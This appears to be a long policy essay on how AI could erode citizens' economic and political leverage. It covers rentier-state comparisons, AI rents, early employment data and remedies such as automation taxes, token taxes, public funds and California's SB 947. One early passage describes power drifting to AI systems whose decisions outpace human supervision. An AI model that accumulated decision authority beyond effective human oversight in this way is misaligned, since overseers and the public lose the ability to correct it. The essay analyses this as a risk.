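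Attempts to fix one system can also weaken another. Suppose AI takes over most paid work and the government replaces the lost wages with a monthly payment. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. In Emerson's terms, the government has gained power over them, even though it meant to help.

This part of the argument shows only that losses can spread. Influence between the three systems can also work in people's favour. For example, voters who lose their jobs can elect a government that restrains the companies responsible, provided they do so while their votes still influence what the government does.

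Kulveit and colleagues leave open whether the lost power goes to a few people. It could instead pass to AI systems, if they make too many decisions too quickly for anyone to supervise. A board might approve whatever its systems propose because it can't follow the reasons, and then the owners would have little more real authority than the staff they dismissed. This outcome might not count as concentration in Stead and Hobbs's sense, since no small group would control it. It would also be harder to reverse in one respect, because there would be nobody to negotiate with or vote out.

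### A simple tax base

The effect of a falling wage share on a government's budget is easy to calculate. Suppose that a country's total income is 100, divided between wages and income from capital, which includes AI. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. If *w* is the share of income that goes to wages, the share of revenue that comes from wages is

0.30w / (0.30w + 0.15(1 − w))

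| Wages, out of total income of 100 | Tax from wages | Tax from capital | Total revenue | Share of revenue from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 75% |
| 40 | 12 | 9 | 21 | 57% |
| 20 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 33% |

The first row resembles the United States, where labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. The tax rates are invented, but many countries do tax wages more heavily than profits. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tax takes about a third of the cost of employing someone (Wossnig, 2026, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*). Corporate taxes provided only 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022.

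As wages fall, the government loses revenue and has less to fear from workers refusing to pay tax. If half of them refused, it would lose 38% of its revenue in the first row but only 17% in the last. It could restore its revenue to 24 in the last row by raising the tax on capital to 22.5%. But wages would then provide only 25% of revenue, so this obvious way to protect public services would make the government rely even less on workers.

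This can happen without workers becoming poorer. Suppose AI triples the country's income to 300 while wages stay at 60. At the original tax rates, revenue rises from 24 to 54, and the share from wages falls from 75% to 33%. Everyone could be content with this for years, since the government can afford better services and nobody's pay has fallen.

A government in the last row still relies on whoever owns the capital. If millions of people own it, the government relies on them as taxpaying owners rather than as workers. But a few AI companies may have more influence over the budget than voters do if those companies own most of the capital. The table leaves out sales taxes, which people pay whatever the source of their income.

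### How large could AI rents be?

Only some capital income is rent. Many companies can buy servers and robots, so competition should push down the profit on them. Wossnig argues that the lasting surplus would come from the AI model itself, because its owner can charge customers well above the cost of running it. In his simulation, machines gradually take over up to about 95% of routine work and 99% of cognitive work.

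The size of the rent depends mainly on two numbers. One is the share of the AI-using sector's output that the model's owner takes as a markup. The other is that sector's share of the whole economy. As a rough guide,

rent as a share of output = markup share × sector share

In the simulation, the markup share starts at 25% and the sector makes up about half of the economy, so the rent should be about 12.5% of output. In the full simulation, the rent is 13%. If the markup share doubles as customers become more dependent, the rent doubles too. If the sector grows to 80% of the economy because AI companies do whole jobs and drive out firms that employ people, the rent is about 20%.

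Wossnig's results for a country whose AI belongs to a foreign company are:

| Assumption | Rent as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| Competition removes the markup | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Markup and sector share stay constant | About an eighth | About 70% |
| The AI sector takes over more of the economy | About a fifth | 95% or more |
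| The owner's pricing power grows | About a quarter | 82% |
| Both of these happen | Nearly half | 95% or more |

The last column assumes that the foreign owner spends all its rent buying the country's capital. If the owner instead took all the rent as goods, it would end up owning nothing, but the country would have less capital and lower output.

Wossnig describes an eighth as a floor, which seems wrong because competition reduces the rent to nothing in his own simulation. He acknowledges that the rent doesn't exist yet, since the leading AI companies were still losing money when he wrote in June 2026. He chose the 25% markup in light of research estimating that large American companies' markups rose from about 21% over cost in 1980 to about 61% in 2016. Economists dispute those estimates, and he calls his own figure illustrative. The range from an eighth to nearly half therefore shows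 how much the result depends on assumptions and isn't a forecast.

The simulation's results for wages are less alarming. If automation creates no new kinds of work, labour's share of income falls to about 40%. If new tasks roughly offset the old ones, it returns to about 60%. At the tax rates in the table above, a government would still get 57% of its revenue from wages in the first case, despite almost complete automation. Wages hold up because Wossnig assumes that people and machines need each other, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. If AI could do that work too, wages could fall much further.

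### Where the comparison with oil holds

Rentier theory is about governments that receive the rent themselves, and the best evidence for it comes from the period after states nationalised their oil industries. The leading AI companies are private, so unless governments take them over or tax them heavily, the companies' owners will gain the independence that oil gave to rulers.

Most countries will also buy AI from foreign companies. A country such as Britain would lose taxes on wages as AI replaced workers, while much of the rent from AI went abroad. Unlike a rentier state, its government would need its citizens' money more than ever, but they would have less to give. The comparison with rentier states fits the United States or China better, since they could earn rents from the rest of the world. In Wossnig's simulation, the country that owns the AI ends up somewhat more unequal than the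 one that imports it, with Gini scores of about 0.60 and 0.54, where 0 means that everyone has the same wealth and 1 means that one person has it all. The importing country looks more equal partly because the people who gain the most live abroad.

An oil field can't leave the country, but an AI company can arrange to receive its income abroad. When the foreign owner in the simulation becomes better at shifting income this way, the host government's revenue from capital falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. Moving the computers makes little difference, because the rent comes from the AI model. A government that fears losing an AI company may therefore have to bargain with it, which a ruler with an oil well doesn't have to do with anyone. This weakens the government but gives no power back to citizens.

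Competition is a bigger problem for the comparison with oil. An oil rent lasts because nobody can create another cheap oil field, but rivals can build a similar model, and open-weight models have recently trailed the best ones by only a few months. If that continues, customers will get most of the benefit through low prices. But in the simulation, competition removes the rent and barely changes labour's share of income, because cheap AI replaces workers just as well as expensive AI does. So Drago and Laine could be wrong about rents and still be right that people would lose leverage, because people's leverage depends on what their work is worth.

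Oil exporters sell mostly to foreigners, so they can prosper while their own people are poor. AI companies sell to businesses that sell to the public, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP. This ought to give the owners of AI a reason to keep people solvent, but that reason applies to them only as a group, as it does to the firms in the layoff model. Kulveit and colleagues also describe an economy that drifts away from consumers, with most activity going into building computing infrastructure and running AI. It is hard to say how likely this is, because somebody would still have to want the output.

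AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because a ruler with oil money still needs soldiers, police and officials, who can turn against him. He would need fewer of them if AI could watch the population, run the administration and operate weapons. AI could also let a government detect protests before they grew, which would weaken the threat that seems to have made Oman's rulers generous. The ruler would then depend on whoever supplied and maintained the AI, but this may not constrain him much, since the US Department of War seems to have replaced Claude quickly.

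### Objections and replies

**Votes don't depend on wages.** An unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and courts are supposed to protect both votes. Retired people do little paid work, yet most democracies spend heavily on them, partly because so many of them vote.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while mattering less. Politicians might rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them, and interpret existing ones. This is plausible, but the mechanism differs from the one in oil states, and it would operate even if the government got all its money from taxing wages. The example of pensioners is also less reassuring than it looks, because pensioners live among working people who expect to retire themselves, and no democracy has yet had an electorate in which hardly anyone works.

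**People could own the AI.** If everyone held shares in AI companies, or received a dividend from a public fund, their gains from automation could replace lost wages, but wouldn't restore their power to withhold work. People whose shares the courts protect would be in a stronger position than people who receive a monthly payment that the legislature can cut, though both would rely on the state to respect the rules.

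**AI may never do everything.** If some tasks still need people, those tasks could become a bottleneck, and wages for them could rise. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible path where wages grow for a while as AI spreads, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Drago and Laine cite simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse in a similar way. But in another of Korinek and Suh's simulations, where the share of tasks that AI can't do falls sharply and then levels off, wages drop and later recover.

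Rising wages today wouldn't settle the question, because they are consistent with both a good outcome and a bad one. The disagreement is about whether people will still do any large group of tasks better or more cheaply than AI. Whether AI remains unable to do the last 10% of the work matters more than whether it can do the first 90%.

The resource curse may not be real. The best-supported claim about oil states is only that oil has helped some existing dictatorships last. If AI income works like oil income, this supports a warning about authoritarian governments that come to own AI. It gives much less support to the idea that AI income would undo an established democracy. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states only as one illustration, so their argument doesn't depend on them, but without them it rests mostly on reasoning about a situation that has never occurred.

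### What has happened to jobs so far

Data from 2026 allow a partial check of Drago and Laine's first stage, in which firms hire fewer juniors without dismissing anyone. The clearest support comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records covering millions of American workers. It found no widespread job loss up to June 2026. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

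The 19% is the gap between young people's employment in the exposed occupations and in the others, not the share of exposed jobs that disappeared. According to Warszawa w Pigułce's *Sztuczna inteligencja nie musi powodować zwolnień. Wystarczy, że nie będzie pracy*, a Polish news report on the study, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the others. If each group started with 100 jobs, they would end with 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Growth in the less exposed jobs therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap. According to the report, employers mainly cut back on hiring.

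France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations, while fewer contracts are ending. Total employment has not changed significantly more at firms that say they use AI intensively than at other firms. Bertheau's *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (2026) gives the size of the fall in hiring.

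Canada is an exception. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had reduced hiring there, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Young people's hiring rate fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI.

| Country and measure | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United States: employment, ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | Down about 11% | Up about 10% |
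| France: permanent hires, ages 21–29, since late 2022 | Down 28.3% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada: hiring rate, ages 15–29, 2022 to 2026 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

The rows are only loosely comparable because these figures measure different things and each study uses its own criteria for which jobs are exposed.

The European evidence is mixed too. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that full-time employment of Germans aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations fell 14% after the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations rose 1.8%. The ifo Institute, which published the figures, cautioned that demographic change and longer education could explain part of the fall among the young.

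Eurofound, an EU agency, instead looked at all 27 member states and found no confirmation that AI had hit young people disproportionately. The share of workers aged 15 to 29 who had recently started a job fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025. For those aged 30 to 49, it fell from 10.2% to 8.9%, a slightly larger drop in proportion. Eurofound also grouped occupations by how much their workers use AI, whereas ifo grouped them by how much of the work AI could do in principle.

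Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among new US graduates didn't spike in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young workers without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed didn't change the result. This suggests that young Americans aren't being shut out of work altogether. It can be reconciled with the payroll data if young people who would once have taken exposed jobs are finding other ones, perhaps worse paid.

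Something seems to be reducing the hiring of young people for exposed jobs in several countries. AI is a plausible cause, as are higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic. Even if AI is entirely responsible, the change is early and limited. Young people in a few occupations earn a small part of all wages, so it would only slightly change what governments rely on. To detect a loss of leverage, researchers would need to track labour's share of income, where public revenue comes from, and, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

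### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed experts in the spring of 2026 about the world in 2035. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that 75% expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and almost 70% believed the leading AI companies would be the most powerful of those actors.

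CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked which type of non-state actor would gain the most leverage from AI. One answer covered both AI labs and large technology firms, and the other named choices were civil society groups, armed groups and criminal networks. Respondents who picked the companies were comparing them with those groups, not with governments, and could not say whether AI labs would gain more than older technology firms.

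Brandt and Segal also report that 68% expected the productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or to a small number of private actors. These were separate answers on the questionnaire, and someone who chose the first might think that most people in rich countries will benefit. The 68% therefore doesn't show agreement that a few owners will take everything.

Among the experts surveyed in Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build the most advanced AI, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens. Respondents aged 35 to 49 were more likely to expect concentration (61%) than those aged 65 or over (32%).

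CFR recruited respondents mainly from its own members and partner institutes, and 237 of the 362 completed every section. Of those who gave details about themselves, 84% were based in North America and 41% were at least 65. Brandt and Segal don't claim the sample is representative. The survey is useful as a record of what one well-informed group feared in 2026, including job losses, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining control over their regulators. But it had no question about whether governments that live on income from AI would stop listening to their citizens.

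## Taxes, public funds and rules that bind all adopters

If adopting AI is a dominant strategy, companies can't solve the problem by promising restraint. Someone has to change how much companies gain from adopting it, or restrict adoption for all competitors at once. Governments can do both, but some of their options would raise money without returning authority to the people who lost it.

### Why a pledge falls apart

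Take the ten firms in the layoff model again. Each automates 66.5% of its tasks, but all of them would earn most at 35%. Suppose that nine of them form a pact to maximise their combined profit. By Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formula, a pact of M firms chooses

a = (s − Mℓ/N)/k

which is 38.5% for nine firms. The tenth stays at 66.5%. Each member then earns 0.051 more per task than before AI arrived, while the holdout earns 0.100 more. It would get only 0.061 if it joined, so it stays out.

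Members also gain by leaving. A firm that left would go from 0.051 to 0.080, even if the other eight kept the pact. With these numbers, any pact of more than three firms loses members this way, and three firms are too few to achieve much.

### Six remedies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested six remedies. The following table applies them to the ten firms, with invented sizes for each remedy:

| Remedy | Example | Firms automate | Joint optimum |
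|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.5% | 35% |
| Retraining | Laid-off workers recover 60% of their wages instead of 30% | 68% | 50% |
| Universal basic income | Any amount | 66.5% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | Any rate below 100% | 66.5% | 35% |
| Profit-sharing | Workers receive 20% of profits | 66.2% | 35% |
| Agreement among firms | Five of the ten join | 52.5% (members), 66.5% (others) | 35% |
| Tax on automated tasks | 0.315 per task | 35% | 35% |

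Retraining narrows the gap because laid-off workers have more to spend, but it closes the gap only if they recover all of their wages. Payments that go only to people who have lost their jobs work the same way. A basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm lays anyone off, so it doesn't affect the decision to automate the next task. A profits tax doesn't affect that decision either, because the choice that maximises a firm's profit also maximises the 80% it keeps after a 20% tax.

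Profit-sharing returns some of the lost spending to the market, but even if workers received all of the profits, the firms would still automate 63.6% of tasks. No firm would share its profits voluntarily, because workers would spend 50 cents of each extra dollar in this market and the firm that paid the dollar would get back only 5 cents.

The tax on automated tasks works because it charges each firm for the harm it ignores. An automated task costs the market *ℓ* in sales, and the firm already bears a tenth of that. The tax covers the rest:

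τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N) = 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315

The tax is 31.5% of the wage for each automated task. The firm now saves 0.7 per task, pays 0.315 in tax and loses 0.035 in sales, so it stops automating when friction reaches 0.35, at 35% of its tasks.

Whether firms would support the tax depends on who gets the money. Each firm pays 0.110, averaged over all its tasks. If the government refunds this to firms in equal lump sums, each firm earns 0.061, about five times what it earns without the tax. If the government spends the money outside the market, each firm loses 0.049, so it is worse off than with no tax. If workers get the money, they spend enough of it on the firms' products for the firms to roughly break even. Firms would therefore want a refund, although laid-off workers have a better claim to the money.

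Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending at least some of the tax revenue on retraining, which would also lower the tax over time. If laid-off workers recovered 60% of their wages, the right tax would fall to 0.18.

The government doesn't have to get the rate exactly right. In the model, the loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual tax and the right one, so a tax half the right size removes three-quarters of the loss. But a tax that is much too high can be worse than none. If workers spent only 5% of their income in the market where they work, the right tax would be about 0.03. A tax of 0.315 would then cost the firms about 80 times as much as the problem it was supposed to fix, even with a full refund. The higher rate could still make sense as a charge for sales lost across the whole economy, but nobody has measured those lost sales.

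### What counts as an automated task?

In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, but real work is harder to divide. Developers in a study by He and colleagues wrote much more code with AI, and it isn't obvious how many of their tasks a tax inspector should count as automated.

Layoffs are easier to observe. From January 2027, a California law, SB 951, will require more detail in the notices that companies must file before mass layoffs. A company that lays people off because of automation will have to name the job functions it is automating and the type of technology, and the state will publish summaries (The National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). Tax officials could use these notices alongside payroll and purchasing records. But the rules on mass layoffs apply only when a workplace with at least 75 people lays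 off 50 or more within 30 days (The National Law Review, *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, 2026). A company that stops hiring junior staff does not have to file a notice, and so far employers seem to have adjusted mainly through hiring.

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more ambitious system. Companies would register their AI agents and robots, estimate how much each contributed to every piece of work, and classify the work by whether the machine replaced people, helped them, created new tasks or took over dangerous ones. Nine factors would then raise or lower a company's tax rate. Syed and colleagues haven't tested the system on real companies.

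One method they suggest for dividing the credit is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds across every possible order of joining. Suppose a lawyer alone can produce a contract worth $100, software alone produces nothing that clients will accept, and together they produce a contract worth $300. The lawyer adds $100 if she comes first and $300 if she comes second, so she gets credit for $200 and the software for $100. If clients then start paying $100 for contracts that no lawyer has checked, the software's credit rises to $150, and so does the company's taxable amount, even though the lawyer and the software still produce the same $300 contract together.

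A company could also avoid the tax by moving work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that countries coordinate or adjust for the tax at the border, as some governments do for carbon. A border adjustment would be difficult to apply, since an imported report looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

The tax could also prevent useful adoption. In the layoff model, if laid-off workers find better-paid jobs, firms automate too little and the right policy is a subsidy. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) also reports a mixed result, using a different model in which households vary in skill and wealth. Automation lowered long-run consumption when it displaced many low-skilled workers and few people owned the gains, but raised consumption when productivity grew faster and ownership was broader. A rough comparison with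 American data put the United States near the boundary between these two outcomes, which isn't a strong basis for a large tax.

In principle, the same kind of tax could protect authority. In the earlier example of 20 organisations, each gained 5 by adopting a supplier's AI but reduced every organisation's bargaining power by 1. A tax of 19 would charge each adopter for the harm to the others, and nobody would adopt. If adoption were worth 25 to each of them, they would all pay the tax and adopt, which is the right result because each gain would exceed the total loss of 20. But governments don't know how to measure lost bargaining power. A tax based on layoffs would miss it, because an organisation can hand its decisions to an outside model without dismissing anyone.

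### Taxing tokens

It might be easier to tax sales of AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and suppliers bill for. With a 10% tax, an AI company that sold $1 of tokens would owe $0.10 to the government of the country where the customer was. The tax would apply only to use by final consumers, so a business that bought AI to produce something else would not pay it. AI companies with revenue below some threshold would be exempt.

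The cloud company running the model would check the AI company's figures and report the tax due. It would first try to verify the number of tokens from outside the model. If that failed, it would base the tax on normal usage for that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model had generated its answers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to do the first two, so for now auditors would need the kind of access that AI companies are most likely to resist.

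The paper describes several ways to evade the tax:

- An AI company could report fewer tokens by dividing the same text differently, or by hiding the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers.
- It could secretly run a different model from the one it reported.
- A user could download an open-weight model and run it privately, so there would be no sale to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest monitoring advanced chips and keeping an international register of them, which would be a large intrusion for the sake of a sales tax.

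Some cloud companies also develop AI models. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to these companies, but each would then be auditing itself.

AI companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving their computers, because it would depend on where their customers are. The tax would help countries that buy AI from abroad and now collect little tax from its suppliers. But the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies, so Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries introduce the tax together.

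The exemption for businesses avoids making every product that uses AI more expensive to produce. It also means that the tax would do almost nothing about layoffs, because an insurer that replaced its reviewers with AI would pay no token tax. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers, which leaves at most $3.3 billion from everyone else. A 10% tax on that amount would have raised about $330 million worldwide. Many consumers also pay a flat monthly fee, so there is no price per token to tax.

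Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens at a percentage of their price. They prefer this to a tax on computation because, they argue, the tax on a given answer wouldn't shrink as models became more efficient. That would be true of a fixed charge per token, but a percentage tax falls with the price, and prices for a given level of performance have been falling very quickly.

### Would the tax make governments depend on AI?

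A tax on AI could worsen the problem that rentier theory describes. Irwin and colleagues warn that governments living on AI income could lose their reason to look after citizens, and conclude that governments should pass a token tax before this happens. They don't explain why the tax wouldn't make governments more dependent on AI income.

The tax on automated tasks increases the government's revenue from workers, but it also makes the government partly dependent on revenue from AI. In the worked example, the tax keeps workers' total income at about 76% of its original level instead of 53%. If the government also taxes wages at 30%, it collects 0.227 per task from workers, compared with 0.160 without the automation tax. It collects another 0.110 from the automation tax itself, so about a third of these receipts comes from AI. A token tax would raise revenue from AI without keeping anyone in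 work, so it would more clearly deepen the government's dependence on AI.

Leaving AI untaxed wouldn't restore citizens' leverage, though. If wages fell, the government would still need to raise money, and AI companies would keep more of their own. If suppliers passed a tax on AI tokens on to millions of customers, it would work as a sort of sales tax, and citizens would still be paying it. But the government would collect it from a few companies, which could threaten to withdraw their services much more easily than their customers could organise a boycott.

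Limits on how the government can spend the money probably matter more than which tax it comes from. Rents are likely to weaken accountability most where rulers can spend them without anyone's permission, and Norway and Alaska have both tried to prevent such spending.

### What Norway and Alaska did with oil money

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and owns part of many oil fields. Since 1996 it has put its oil income into a fund that invests only abroad, which keeps the money from overheating the economy at home. Under a 2001 rule, the government's spending from the fund should average, over good and bad years, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government now estimates at 3% a year. At the end of 2024 the fund held about 19.7 trillion kroner, or roughly 3.5 million kroner (more than $300,000) for each Norwegian.

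Norwegians receive no dividend from the fund. Parliament spends the return through the ordinary budget and could change the rule, because it is a political commitment and not part of the constitution. Citizens therefore control the fund about as well as they control their parliament. That works well in Norway, but a fund with the same rules might do little to restrain a dictator.

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund, whose principal the legislature can't spend. Since 1982 the fund has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment but did increase part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

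The dividend was less secure than the fund, which Alaskans had a right to keep intact. In 2016, during a budget crisis, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend needs the legislature's approval every year, like other spending, so Alaskans had no enforceable right to their share of the fund's income.

Still, the dividend seems to have made people protective of the fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using some of its earnings to pay for government. A yearly payment gives people an obvious reason to notice what politicians do with public money, and Norway's arrangement may not. But the payment could also make people favour the dividend over spending on schools or roads, or make them favour more drilling.

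### Funds for AI income

Proposals for AI funds differ mainly in who would have to pay. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Sam Altman's American Equity Fund, from his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, would be financed by taxes on large companies and land. Syed and colleagues' Public Automation Wealth Fund would combine a levy on automation with small stakes in companies that receive major public support.

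| Proposal | Who pays | What they pay | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign up | A share of profits above a very high threshold | Humanity in general, with the details left open |
| American Equity Fund | Large companies and landowners | 2.5% of market value each year in shares, and 2.5% of land value in cash | Adult citizens, in cash and shares |
| Public Automation Wealth Fund | Companies that automate, and companies with public grants, computing or contracts | Part of an automation levy, and 1–5% of the supported companies' equity | Citizens through dividends, displaced workers, education and public services |

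The Windfall Clause is voluntary, but it avoids some of the problems of a pledge to automate less. A company signs before it knows whether it will ever earn profits large enough to trigger the clause, so signing costs it little at the time. The promise is meant to be legally binding, but a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough not to pay.

A fund's payout depends heavily on the size of its stake. In Wossnig's simulation, AI rents were about 13% of output, so a fund that owned 5% of the companies earning them would receive about 0.65% of output. In an economy of $30 trillion with 340 million people, that would be about $570 per person a year, which would be welcome but wouldn't replace a wage. Altman's yearly transfers of shares would add up to much more.

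A 5% stake would also give the public little say in how an AI company behaves. A majority stake would give it much more, but the government would probably cast the votes. *Three Pathways to Mitigating AI Power Concentration* (Prewitt, 2025) argues that controlling the leading models would make governments hard to hold accountable. Giving shares directly to citizens would avoid this problem as long as they kept them. Many would sell, perhaps because they needed the money, and ownership could become concentrated again.

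An AI fund would be easiest to protect if voters agreed on its rules while they still had other kinds of leverage. Norway had a well-established democracy before it found oil, and Alaska amended its constitution before most of its oil money arrived.

### California's rule on firing

A government can also require every adopter to take the same precaution. An employer that carefully reviews each dismissal has higher costs than a rival that lets software decide. If the law requires all employers to carry out these reviews, careful employers are no longer at a disadvantage, at least against competitors in the same state.

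California adopted a rule of this kind on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) had called the bill the first of its kind in the country. Its text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, applies from 1 July 2027 to private employers and most public ones:

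- An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- If it relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, using either the system's own data or other evidence such as personnel files, work samples or interviews.
- If the employer can't corroborate the system's output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
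- The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person reviewed the result. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

The definition of a system is broad enough to include statistical software that produces a score, classification or recommendation, so a simple attendance tracker could count. Such software is common. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool for automated management.

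The range of decisions is much narrower. The law doesn't require human review of hiring, promotion, pay or work schedules, and it doesn't stop a company from replacing a whole department with AI. It also exempts some aviation and defence work, and workers whose union contract clearly waives it and protects them from "algorithmic management" in some other way.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. It would have covered independent contractors and required employers to tell workers before using such systems for most employment decisions. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom shared the concern about misuse but thought the bill placed unfocused demands on businesses using harmless tools. Business groups had also opposed it. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reports that the California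 Chamber of Commerce objected to the cost for small businesses that use contractors and warned that overregulating AI could make the state less competitive.

This opposition is some evidence against the idea that employers are trapped. Firms in the layoff model would welcome a rule that restrained all of them equally, provided it didn't cost them more than it saved. The Chamber evidently expected costs without those savings. Even if employers are right about their own interests, the rule could still be good for employees.

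Lawmakers weakened the new bill as well. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) includes summaries of successive drafts. Earlier drafts let workers sue for damages themselves, gave them copies of their last 12 months of data, and covered "deactivation", which is how apps dismiss gig workers. The final law drops all three, although the word "deactivation" remains in one clause on the burden of proof, which lawyers may be able to use.

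The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors are now mainly responsible for enforcement. The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that employees might still bring claims under a separate state law that lets them enforce the labour code. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a proper review costs $100 in a manager's time and an employer that skips it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. The expected penalty is then $50, so skipping the review is cheaper. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which could easily make skipping the review more expensive, but only if someone brings a case.

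One provision does help employees considerably. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps because only the employer knows how it reached the decision. But the law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might try to escape the duties by having a manager sign a separate statement of reasons.

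### Does required review return real authority?

A reviewer regains real authority if she can reach a different conclusion and the employer has to accept it. SB 947 provides part of this by giving legal force to her finding that the output is misleading. The nurse with a long queue of insurance requests had no such legal backing.

The law works best when the reviewer has information the software lacks. The National Law Review's example is a system that flags an employee for being absent too often. A manager checks the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the output.

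Suppose instead that the software ranks warehouse staff by speed and recommends dismissing the slowest. The reviewer can check the same records, confirm that the employee was the slowest, and truthfully say she has corroborated the result. The law doesn't make her consider whether speed was a good reason to dismiss anyone, so the real authority stays with whoever chose that measure.

SB 947 also sets no minimum time for a review and requires no particular training for reviewers. As AI becomes more reliable, employers will have to pay more to keep reviewers attentive, and a law that only requires a person to look at the decision doesn't change that. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies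 require, and that the policies can make faulty software seem more legitimate. Employees who read that a person has corroborated their dismissal may be less likely to challenge it.

Another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Such a rule may be more likely to work because a doctor has independent expertise and could lose her licence, though she still needs time to apply that expertise.

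Testing whether these rules work would be fairly cheap. Employers could report how often reviewers overrule the software, and regulators could plant known mistakes in its output to see whether reviewers catch them, but SB 947 requires neither. Missing the planted mistakes would show that reviewers were careless, whereas a low rate of disagreement might only mean that the software was usually right.

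### Bargaining by workers and data suppliers

Workers themselves can also negotiate limits on AI. In the layoff model, an agreement between one firm and its staff helps only a little, because when a firm lays off workers, other firms lose most of the resulting sales. An industry-wide agreement avoids this problem.

In 2023, after a 148-day strike, the Writers Guild of America reached an agreement with the major film and television studios. The studios may not require writers to use AI, and may not use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Because the agreement covers all these studios, none of them can save money by being the first to ignore it. But the writers won it by refusing work that the studios still needed people to do, and only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union.

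AI companies also need text, images and data, and the people who produce these could bargain together. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, note that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. An AI company can easily ignore a journalist who asks for payment, because thousands of others have written similar articles. If most news organisations negotiated through one representative, the company would have fewer alternatives. The representative could demand payment, and also limits on how the company used the material or reports on that use.

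Prewitt wants these representatives to act something like unions, with a legal duty to serve their members. He doubts that specialised data is essential to the best general models, but he thinks its owners could combine it with open models to compete in particular fields. For instance, hospitals might pool their records to build a system that is better at diagnosis than a general model.

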